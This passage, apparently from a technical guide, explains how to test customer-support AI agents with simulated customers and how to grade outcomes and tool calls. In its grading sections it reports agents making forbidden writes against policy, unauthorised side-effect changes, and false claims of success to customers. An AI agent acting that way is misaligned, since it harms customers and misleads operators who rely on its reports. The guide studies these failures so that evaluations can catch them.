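| Sandbox database | Code changes the record | Final records, tool calls, messages | Ways in which production differs, such as timeouts and permissions |
| Program written by a model | Generated code changes a saved record | The same, if the code is right | The same, plus any behaviour missing from the sample calls |
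| Answers invented by a model | Nothing, though later answers should reflect it | Tool calls and messages | Everything behind the tool, including whether the write would have worked |

### Snowglobe at Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its card-support agents in Brazil. Nubank uses Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI.

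1. The team supplies a description of the agent and its tool definitions. It can add a prompt that narrows the run to certain use cases, and past conversations from which Snowglobe extracts use cases, writing styles and how common each is.
2. Snowglobe infers the agent's use cases, the types of customer and the kinds of conversation that would call on each tool. It also builds an "agent profile", which models how the tools relate and what data each should return.
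3. An orchestrating model allocates conversations across use cases and styles. It gives each persona some starting data and a trajectory plan for how that data should change during the conversation.
4. The persona talks with the agent and writes each message in response to the agent's last one.
5. When the agent calls a tool that could read or change customer data, Snowglobe intercepts the call. The model handling the persona invents an answer that fits its starting data and the agent profile.
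6. The conversation ends when the persona has achieved its goal, when the goal looks unreachable or when the conversation hits a limit, such as the maximum number of turns.

The process uses no database. One model plays the customer and also writes the tool answers, so the customer's story should agree with the records, but details from the records could also slip into the customer's messages. About 25% of simulated conversations stopped at the maximum of eight customer messages, while only 10.6% of real ones had eight or more. The limit probably cut some simulated conversations short, and a grader shouldn't treat those as ordinary failures.

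For comparison, Alcobaça and colleagues built a simple baseline from two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first plays a customer with a name, city, problem and tone. They instructed it to write short messages in informal Brazilian Portuguese with occasional typos, and to leave once the agent has solved the problem or transferred the conversation, with a limit of ten messages. The second receives each tool call and returns a realistic result, which it is instructed to keep consistent with earlier ones. The baseline has the same background information and mix of scenarios as Snowglobe but no coverage plan, trajectory plans or agent profile.

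Snowglobe's scores tracked the live ranking of agent versions better than the baseline's did. But the baseline was handicapped because its simulated customer's prompt also contained the agent's tool definitions and product requirements, which no real customer would know. A two-model simulator that leaves this information out of the customer's prompt might do better and would be a reasonable first attempt for a small team.

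Most of Nubank's engineering effort went into connecting the agent to the simulator and keeping tool formats, examples and authentication up to date. Read-only tools, such as knowledge-base search, could stay live. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls, but they couldn't show whether the bank's own systems would carry out requests correctly or quickly.

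### Phone agents

Testing a phone agent requires a simulated caller who speaks over a noisy line with imperfect timing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) converts the simulated customer's text to speech in a range of accents, adds traffic or chatter and an occasional dog bark, compresses the sound to telephone quality and drops about 2% of the audio frames. The caller normally waits for one second of silence before speaking, but may also interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" or say "hold on" to someone else in the room. The simulation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, independently of real time, so the model playing the caller can take as long as it needs while the test still measures the agent's delay. On 278 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time in text. Three voice agents from late 2025 and early 2026 succeeded 31–51% of the time on a clear line and 26–38% under realistic conditions.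 The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so the test can't detect whether that speech is hard to understand. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) adds finer control over interruptions, which it can time by how much of the agent's reply has played or whether a tool call is still running. It can therefore test what happens when a caller changes their mind just as the agent is making a booking.

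### How a simulator spoils a run

A simulated customer can make mistakes of its own, and the agent may then pass or fail for the wrong reason.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals everything at once | Gives name and phone number in the first message | Search for facts from the brief that appear before the agent asks |
| Drifts from its goal | Returns two items when it should return one and exchange the other | Track each part of the goal after every turn |
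| Accepts a wrong answer | Settles for store credit when it wanted a refund to its card | Compare the final result with the limits in the brief |
| Speaks as the agent | Offers help or solves the problem itself | Search for such messages; try the simulator on a dummy agent that asks it for the answer |
| Invents facts or actions | Reports switching off airplane mode without doing so | Check facts against the brief and actions against the customer's tool log |
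| Stops at the wrong time | Agrees to a change and leaves, or talks until the turn limit | Flag stop signals alongside consent or a question, and episodes that hit the limit |

The most common fault of the simulated customers in Jain and Sandhu's test was disclosing information too early, even though every simulator had the instruction to "Disclose information progressively." This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, but in successful episodes the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had said too much. Early disclosure can therefore spoil a test of whether the agent verifies identity or looks things up, even when the outcome is right. Straying from the goal was much rarer but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

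Estimates of how often simulators go wrong depend on what counts as an error. Jain and Sandhu found that the customer violated its instructions in 24.4% of successful episodes. In Sierra's banking test, annotators found errors serious enough to prevent success in only 4 of 194 episodes. These figures are compatible because most violations don't prevent success. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues said their simulator was more reliable because the customer's tools limit what it can do. But in Jain and Sandhu's test, 39.7% of telecom episodes were successes in which the customer had broken its instructions.

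*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines goal drift in about 50 conversations in which two small models played the customer. In 33% of the failures, the customer forgot or confused parts of its goal. In 23% it contradicted its brief, and in 21% it ended the conversation at the wrong time. In the rest, it ran out of turns or got stuck on one part of the goal.

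To fix this, they split the goal into parts and have a language model update each part's status after every turn. A part can be incomplete, complete or "attempted", which means the customer tried but was prevented by something outside its control. Dana's cancellation should end as attempted, and a tracker without that status would wrongly mark her down for accepting a correct refusal. Showing the simulator the current statuses before each message improved its adherence to the goal by up to 5.4 percentage points.

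*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) brings back the stack of pending items from older rule-based simulators. Before each message, a language model adds, removes or edits items on the stack or leaves it unchanged, and a separate step writes the message. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, this raised an LLM judge's score for the customer's behaviour from 73.1% to 91.3% on the shop tasks and from 75.1% to 87.0% on the airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose by 14 points on the shop tasks but fell by about 5 points on the airline tasks. A better-behaved customer can evidently raise or lower the agent's success rate, so that rate doesn't measure the simulator's quality.

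A model trained to help can easily slip into speaking as the agent when it plays the customer. To test for this, Naous and colleagues had the simulated customer ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the customer for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the customer role only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for a model trained on real users' messages. GPT-4o is an old model, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer one.

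When a log can show whether the simulated customer acted correctly, code is a safer check than an LLM judge. On the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu compared the customer's tool calls with the required ones and found 54 episodes with a missing action. An LLM judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of those episodes.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulators, including early stopping and approval of broken work, and tested whether four existing sets of checks caught them. None caught more than six, and some of their combined scores were higher for simulated customers that had been told to accept broken work. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they had designed those checks with such faults in mind, and the conversations were about building things like apps and games. A support team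 can copy the method by telling a few simulated customers to accept any answer and seeing whether its checks detect this.

### Discarding bad runs

Discarding spoiled episodes can bias the score. Suppose an agent handles 100 episodes, passing 72 of 80 short ones and 8 of 20 long ones, for a true success rate of 80%. The simulator loses track in half of the long episodes, regardless of how well the agent is doing. Discarding those ten leaves 76 passes in 90 episodes, or 84.4%. The agent looks better only because the test now contains fewer difficult conversations. Rerunning a scenario until it produces a clean episode has a similar effect, since short conversations are more likely to come out clean. The agent may also have caused the simulator's error, for example by asking a confusing question.

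Reviewers can introduce their own bias if they look for simulator faults only among the failures. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 episodes, and simulator faults spoil a fifth of the passes and a fifth of the failures. Removing only the spoiled failures raises the score to 74.5%, while removing all the spoiled episodes leaves it at 70%.

A strict filter can also discard a lot of good data. Zhou and colleagues set the best of the earlier checks to let through only 5% of the groups of runs with planted approval of broken work. At that setting, it kept 26% of the sound groups.

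Correcting a simulated customer's faulty message before the agent sees it is better than discarding the episode afterward. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, adding a step that revises the simulated user's messages raised the share of dialogues that human annotators judged faultless from 82.5% to 97.5%. For the bad episodes that remain, the team should set the rules for discarding in advance and apply them without knowing whether the agent passed. It should also report how many episodes it discarded for each agent and type of scenario, and how much the score could vary depending on how those episodes are counted. In the first example, the score is 76% if all ten discarded episodes count as failures and 86% if they all count as passes.

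## How simulated customers differ from real people

A simulated customer can follow its brief without mistakes and still be easier to serve than a person. To measure the difference, two research groups had paid participants play the customer in τ-bench, and Nubank compared its simulated customers with its own chat logs. In all three comparisons, simulated customers wrote differently from people. Their effect on the agent's success rate was less consistent, as they made some tasks look too easy and others too hard.

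### 451 people in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 adults in the US played the customers in the 165 original τ-bench tasks. Each participant read a customer's brief, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 until the task seemed finished, and then filled in a survey. Three groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. An LLM judge screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those where the participant had played the role properly. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

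The researchers' User-Sim Index averages six scores, each out of 100, to summarise how closely a model resembles the participants. In the table, the "People" column shows how well the three groups of participants agreed with one another, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is the model with the highest index.

| Part | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, dashes, repeated phrases | 87.4 | 45.1 |
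| Information pattern | How much the customer says at the start, ID numbers per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt and certainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Survey ratings | Scores given to the agent afterwards | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
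| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The first four parts come from counts. For each count, the score is twice the smaller of the model's and the participants' values, divided by the sum of the two, times 100. For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and the participants did so in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 47.6. The survey part is 100 minus the average difference between the model's ratings and the participants', as a percentage of the rating scale.

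The last part uses a calibration error. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, according to the agent's average success rate across all the simulators. Within each band they took the difference between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people, ignoring its sign, and then averaged the bands in proportion to their size:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of tasks in the band) × |simulated success − human success|

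DeepSeek-V3.1 had an error of 0.119, or about 12 percentage points, which gives it a score of 88.1.

The models' style was the least human part of their behaviour. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1%. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier answered a request for name and ZIP code with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, stated exactly what it wanted and finished in three turns. More capable models were not necessarily better at imitating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

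The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the participants. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The researchers think this is because simulated customers volunteer information, put up with errors and rarely get annoyed. That is plausible, though the comparison doesn't show how much each habit contributes. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or play users than with the human participants, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the briefs.

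For a team that wants to estimate a success rate, the calibration error matters more than the index, and the two can disagree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was only 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of participants. That is probably about as low as the error could get in this study, because with one conversation per task in each group, chance alone would produce an error of roughly that size. Newer models still have this error. In *MIMESIS*, GPT-5.5 had a calibration error of 0.188 on τ-bench, compared with 0.069 for the simulator trained for that work.

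On 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages containing polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people on the same tasks. But it expressed doubt in 13% of messages, about twice the human rate, and its use of dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Emotional language became rarer, despite the instruction. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

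One small experiment doesn't rule out that a better prompt would work, but *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also reports that personas can make simulated customers behave more like people while making the agent's results less like those it gets with real people. In its test on τ²-bench, the agent succeeded with 61% of people. When Llama 3.1 8B simulated the customers, the agent's success rate was closest to 61% if the model had no persona.

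### What participants counted as success

In the survey, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. τ-bench's state comparison checks the final database against the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the episodes that failed this check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes.

This doesn't mean the state comparison was wrong 70.6% of the time. Participants judged from the customer's side, so an agent that cancelled a booking against the airline's policy could look successful to them. Many of the original answer keys were also faulty, and a participant who asked for something slightly different from the brief could cause a mismatch without noticing. Participants did recognise many correct refusals. When they reported that policy prevented the task and that the agent explained this clearly, the episode passed the state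 comparison 81% of the time.

A team that wants to know whether customers are satisfied has to measure satisfaction separately, and a simulated customer's rating is a poor substitute for a real customer's. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants and scored the agent 1.11 points higher than they did, on average, on a three-point scale for how human it seemed. It also overstated willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

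### Four countries and two dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulation works equally well for different groups of customers. They recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country. Each participant did four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench with an agent running on GPT-4o. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed.

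As in Jain and Sandhu's test, the choice of simulator affected the results. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on the 18 tasks, compared with 50.0% in simulation. These averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with only 39.0% of people on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

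The first of these gaps is partly a product of the design. Because simulated results defined the levels, any error in a 0% score had to be an underestimate, and a few more simulated runs might have produced a success. The gap on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. If those tasks had scored only 60% through bad luck, further runs would have moved them up towards the average for all shop tasks, about 68%, not down to 39%. Still, each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

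The errors also differed between groups of participants:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two US groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not significant. The researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from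 dialect itself. A company that relied on the simulated success rate of 50.0% would have estimated fairly accurately how well its agent served the first group, but greatly overestimated how well it served the second.

Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite expressions sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6. These comparisons are rough because the researchers sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels each time, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level with the politeness instruction.

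### Nubank's own logs

Alcobaça and colleagues compared Nubank's simulated customers with real customers waiting for a bank card. They used 4,000 live conversations and 1,000 simulated ones from the Snowglobe simulator, spread evenly over four versions of the card-delivery agent.

| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at most 50 words in total | 89.0% | 22.4% |
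| Wrote at least 200 words in total | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| Sent at most two messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Median number of messages | 3 | 6 |

Nubank also had a sample of real chats about other matters, and those customers wrote a median of 20 words, so the subject of the conversations doesn't explain the difference in length. Nearly a quarter of the real card-delivery customers sent just one message. An agent that handles simulated customers well may therefore have been tested very little on people who type a few words and expect an answer.

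A second test compared what the conversations were about. A model converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and the team measured the distance between the average embeddings of the real and simulated conversations. For every agent version, the simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than the off-topic chats were. This test is easy to pass, because any two conversations about late cards will resemble each other.

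Simulated users can behave very differently from real ones even when their conversations look similar. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in chats about coding and writing. When they embedded the raw conversations, every simulator looked close to real users. They then had a language model describe how each user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers, and embedded those descriptions instead. For coding chats, on a measure where 0 means identical, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. One of the best simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users and added thanks and greetings that real users seldom wrote.

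In Nubank's third test, seven of its experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, without the tool calls, and labelled each as real or simulated. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones (84%) and 35 of the simulated ones (70%), where guessing would have given about 50% for each. The experts could usually tell the two apart, though the simulated customers sometimes fooled them. Nubank could still use scores from simulated conversations to identify the best and worst agent versions.

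Software is better than people at telling simulated customers from real ones. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish a telecom company's real support chats from imitations. One classifier identified conversations written by GPT-4o-mini every time. A much smaller model, trained on about 88,000 of the company's chats, produced conversations that volunteers could hardly tell from real ones, but the classifier was still right 97.7% of the time. Since the same model had written both sides of these conversations, the classifier may have recognised the imitation agent rather than the customer. On single customer messages in otherwise real chats, its accuracy was 92.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 77.9% for the small model.

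GPT-4o-mini rated the customers it simulated 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic, because real customers can be less coherent than simulated ones. Human ratings call for the same caution. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with service experience gave simulated complainants an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism, but such a figure means little unless the same people also rate real complaints.

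### Paid participants are not live customers

The participants in both human studies were playing a part, so they may be a poor standard for judging simulated customers, a concern that predates language models. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared recruited callers with real callers to a bus-information line because it was unclear whether the two behaved alike. Some phone systems that did well in the laboratory had done worse with the public. *Beyond Turing* (2019) argues that real users respond very differently from paid ones.

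Role-playing could raise or lower the agent's success rate, so the rate with live customers could be above or below the 63.6% measured with participants in the first study. A participant has the order number and every other necessary fact on the screen, has no money at stake and is paid to finish. A live customer may not find the number, or may give up and phone instead. But a participant can also misread the brief and ask for the wrong item, while a live customer usually knows what they want. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% in the first study may also come from participants' mistakes, although the screening should have removed the worst cases.

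The objection is much weaker against the findings about behaviour, because people and models had the same briefs and the same agent, and the models still played the customer differently. Nubank's customers were not playing a part, and the difference in length there was very large. Paid participants may write more like simulated customers than real customers do. In the four-country study, participants averaged 11 to 14 words per message and simulated customers 13. At Nubank, the medians imply roughly six words per message for real customers and 18 for simulated ones. The languages and requests differed, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that studies with paid participants could understate how unusual simulated customers are.

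### A check on a team's own logs

A team with a live agent can avoid the problem of role-playing by comparing its simulated customers with the real customers in its logs. The procedure below combines the most useful parts of these studies.

1. **Draw and split the sample.** Take several hundred recent conversations with one version of the agent, including abandoned ones, and remove personal data. Use half to improve the simulator and keep the other half for the comparison, so that the simulator can't do well just by copying its examples. Then divide the comparison half in two. The difference between those two sets of real customers shows how much variation to expect from chance.

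2. **Rebuild the logged customers.** For each conversation in the comparison half, list everything the customer asked for and every fact they gave. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) sets a useful rule for this: the simulated customer must express every original request and add none. As in Dana's brief, the customer knows nothing beyond the listed facts. Run these customers against the agent version that produced the logs, with tool answers that match the original records.

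3. **Count simple things.** Compare words per message, messages per conversation, facts in the opening message, polite expressions, questions and the share of customers who leave early. Look at the whole spread as well as the average. If the two real sets have 88% and 90% of customers writing at most 50 words and the simulated set has 22%, no further statistics are necessary.

4. **Have staff pick out the real customer.** Show experienced support staff a real and a simulated conversation about the same request, in the same format, and ask which is real and why. *SWE-Together* (2026) used this design for coding sessions. In 312 judgments, people took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points, so they did no better than chance. With 100 judgments the margin is about 10 points. A simple classifier based on word counts is a cheap addition.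 It will probably catch almost any simulator, so it works best as a diagnosis: the words it relies on show what to fix.

5. **Compare the outcomes.** Logs have no answer keys, so a member of staff has to decide from the conversation and the records whether the agent handled each request correctly. The same person should judge the simulated episodes by the same standard, ideally without knowing which are which. Then calculate the success rates by type of request. Types that the team has defined in advance avoid the trouble with difficulty levels based on simulated results.

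Suppose the last step gives these results:

| Type of request | Share of conversations | Success with real customers | Success with simulated customers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple request | 50% | 90% | 94% | 4 |
| Several requests at once | 30% | 60% | 78% | 18 |
| Request that the policy forbids | 20% | 70% | 50% | 20 |

The agent succeeds with 77.0% of real customers and 80.4% of simulated ones, a gap of 3.4 points. The calibration error is larger, at 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 20 = 11.4 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall rates. The simulator makes complicated requests too easy, perhaps because it lists them neatly, and refusals too hard, perhaps because it argues for longer than real customers do. The team can read those episodes to check these explanations, then change one thing in the simulator and repeat the comparison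 on fresh logs. If the team has enough data and may lawfully use it, it should also compare customers by language, region and age.

Using a second simulator can also narrow the gap. In the coding chats, Mehri and colleagues reduced it from 0.246 to 0.226 by choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation. Combining two similar models didn't help. Running both simulators also shows how much the agent's success rate depends on the simulator.

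Before its agent is live, a team can only compare its simulated customers with people who wrote to human staff or to an older chatbot. Opening messages are the safest to compare because customers write them before the agent has said much. To check the rest of the conversation, the team can follow the recommendation in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* and have people complete a small set of easy and hard scenarios from every area the agent covers. If two candidate agents rank in a different order with people than with the simulator, the team shouldn't use simulated scores to choose between them.

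## Scoring the outcome and the tool calls

After an episode ends, fixed code can check most facts about it, such as which records changed and which tool calls ran. Suppose a customer of τ-bench's online shop has received two blue water bottles, one large and one small, in the same order. They want to exchange the large one for a red one of the same size, which costs $3.20 more. A correct agent makes one call to `exchange_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the large blue bottle, the large red bottle and the customer's card, and tells the customer about the extra $3.20.

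### State comparison step by step

For a state comparison, the scenario lists only the expected writes, and the grader works out the expected database from them.

1. Load the starting records into a fresh copy of the database and run the expected writes on it. In this case there is only the one exchange.
2. Take the database that the agent worked on, or rebuild it by replaying the agent's tool calls on a second fresh copy.
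3. Compute a hash of each database, a short code that changes if any value in the database changes. The database score is 1 if the hashes match and 0 if they don't.
4. Search the agent's messages for each piece of required information, here "3.20". The information score is 1 if every piece appears and 0 otherwise.
5. Multiply the two scores, so that the episode passes only if both are 1.

This is the scoring rule that Yao and colleagues introduced. Extra lookups don't affect the score.

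In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added three more checks: whether the final state meets set conditions, whether the agent made the expected tool calls, and whether a language model judges certain statements about the conversation to be true. Each scenario uses some of the five checks, and multiplying their results gives its score (*SpeechGym*, 2026). A "pass" can therefore mean different things in different parts of the benchmark. In Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation from the UK AI Security Institute, an airline episode passes if the tool calls are right and a model finds that the agent met the stated goals, while most banking episodes depend on the database comparison.

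A failed hash comparison shows only that something differs. The test runner in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, also lists the fields that differ. For the water bottles, the list might show that the small bottle is awaiting exchange and the large one isn't, so a reviewer could see immediately what went wrong.

The fresh copies matter because τ-bench's original scoring function resets the agent's own database, replays the expected writes there and never restores it. The benchmark's own runner avoids the problem by saving a hash of the agent's database first. But *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) used a separate program to score each episode again after it had ended, and by then the database held the correct answer. Of 4,320 episodes, 4,194 passed the database check, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the agents' calls on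 clean databases. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

A replayed tool call may not return the same result as it did in the original episode. If the tool depends on the current time, scoring has to use the scenario's clock too.

A team can catch many such faults by testing the grader on episodes with known answers. Chen requires the grader to pass the reference solution, fail an agent that does nothing, and fail an agent that recites the required information without making the required database changes. The grader should also give the same result when it scores an episode twice, and leave the database unchanged. Chen planted faults in three graders and ran a set of eight such tests on them. The tests caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved detectably differently from the original. They missed the same fault in all three graders,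 one that hid the grader's own errors.

The text search in step 4 is the crudest part. An agent that wrongly quotes $13.20 passes, because "13.20" contains "3.20", and one that writes the correct amount as "$3.2" fails. Extracting the amounts from each message and comparing them as numbers is safer. Even then, the right number can appear in a wrong statement, such as "you'll get $3.20 back". Explanations are even harder to check, because an agent can refuse a cancellation in many ways, so they usually need an LLM judge.

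### When several end states are right

To make sure each brief in τ-bench's shop allowed only one outcome, the designers ran every task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. Having a single right answer makes grading simple, but it also makes the simulated customers unusually specific about what they want, whereas a real customer might be happy with any colour except blue.

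The grader should accept every end state that both the policy and the customer's stated wishes allow. If the customer says either red or green is fine, an exchange for either color is correct. If they asked for red and it is in stock, an exchange for green is wrong, even if the simulated customer goes along with it. When only two or three end states qualify, the team can list them all and pass an episode that matches any of them.

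Conditions on the final state work better when a task has many acceptable outcomes. The telecom scenarios use only such conditions, for example that the phone has service. But changes that no condition covers go unchecked, so an agent could exchange the right bottle, cancel an unrelated order and still pass.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) closes that gap by grading the difference between the databases before and after the episode. Each condition specifies the kind of change (added, deleted or updated), the table, the required field values and the number of such changes. Any change that no condition covers counts as a side effect, and the task fails. The bottle scenario could allow exactly one exchange, of the large blue bottle for a large red or green one, and no other changes.

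Some differences should never count, such as a timestamp or the wording of an internal note. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that another tool-calling benchmark, BFCL, failed agents over punctuation and irrelevant fields. In one batch of 50 tasks, 20 of the 25 failures had the label "state mismatch", which covered both these trivial differences and real mistakes. As with wrong answer keys, someone has to read the failures to tell the two apart.

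### A cheaper check: was a write expected?

Working out the full expected database for every scenario takes time. Im tested a much simpler check that only requires knowing whether the agent should change the database at all in each scenario, and compares that with whether it did.

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| **Write expected** | Correct action | Missed action |
| **No write expected** | Premature write | Correct refusal |

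Im took the first fact from the answer key, which either contains a write or doesn't, and the second from the tool log. Im counted a write only if the tool returned a result other than an error. The forbidden cancellation described earlier is a premature write, and this check caught all 11 such episodes that human annotators had confirmed.

The four labels are also more informative than a pass rate. Without added safeguards, Im's agents made premature writes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of shop episodes. A team that saw only the pass rate could easily miss that the airline agent's main problem was giving in.

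The check doesn't cover what the agent wrote, so it counts exchanging the wrong bottle as a correct action. Its results differed from the benchmark's own scoring in 23.9% of Im's 2,160 episodes, and in nearly all of those cases the check was more lenient. It also handles mixed requests poorly. If a customer asks for one permitted and one forbidden cancellation, a single write of either kind is labeled "correct action". Setting a separate expectation for each request would fix this with little extra work.

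Im suggests that the team running a live service could specify, for each type of request, whether the agent should change a record. That would work for a change of address, but whether the agent should cancel a booking depends on the booking itself, so the team would need a rule that checks the record.

### Grading the calls themselves

**Tool and arguments.** The grader looks in the log for each expected write and compares the tool's name and arguments. Record numbers should match exactly and amounts should match in numeric value, but a free-text reason can vary. List order can matter. For example, the exchange tool takes a list of old items and a list of new items. If the tool pairs them by position, a grader that sorts each list before comparing them won't detect that the agent has swapped two replacements.

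A grader that checks only for the expected call can miss errors caused by extra calls. In an example from *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), the task is to add 20 units of fuel to a tank. An agent that adds 20 and then another 10 has made the expected call but left the wrong amount in the tank.

**Lookups before a write.** The agent should read the order before it exchanges anything. The grader should check that the lookup returned the right record, with the necessary fields, before the write. Checking only that the agent called the lookup tool is insufficient. In a test reported in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers withheld evidence that the agents needed before acting. In 66 episodes the agent acted anyway, and in 65 of those it had called the relevant lookup tool.

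**Duplicates.** A write that times out may still have succeeded, so an agent that retries it may make the same change twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with pairs of timeouts that looked identical to the agent, although the write had succeeded in one and failed in the other. The grader read a ledger of every change that took effect. Li scored separately whether the required changes were in place at the end and whether each had happened only as often as required. A double charge that the agent later refunded could pass the first test but not the second.

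The leading models duplicated a write in only 0.5% of episodes when a lookup could show what had happened to the original request, but in 56% when that request was still being processed and the lookup found nothing. This failure is largely a problem with the tool. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a code attached to a request so that the service can detect a repeat and carry out the request only once. When keys were available for every write, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

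Timeouts also make Im's rule for reading the log unreliable, because the rule assumes that an error means no write occurred. Where timeouts are possible, the grader has to take its count from the database rather than the log.

**Side effects.** An agent can complete the customer's request but also make extra changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares each write in the log with an explicit set of authorised writes and reports violations even in successful runs. Comparing the final state of the database with the expected state catches side effects that remain in the records, but misses those the agent reversed and those outside the database, such as an email to the wrong person.

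**False claims.** An agent may tell the customer it has done something it never did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) searched the last message of 1,730 failed τ²-bench episodes for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", and for admissions of failure, such as "unable". An episode counted as a false success if that message contained a claim and no admission. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the customer can check the phone.

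Those figures probably overstate how often agents invent actions. Advani's patterns don't match each claim to a call, so they could also count an agent that exchanged the wrong bottle and reported an exchange. A stricter check links each kind of claim to a tool and looks for a successful call earlier in the log. It should also compare quantities. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports uploading five files when two of the uploads failed. The grader should record the false report separately from the failed action, because a customer who hears that the upload failed can try again.

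### When to grade the path

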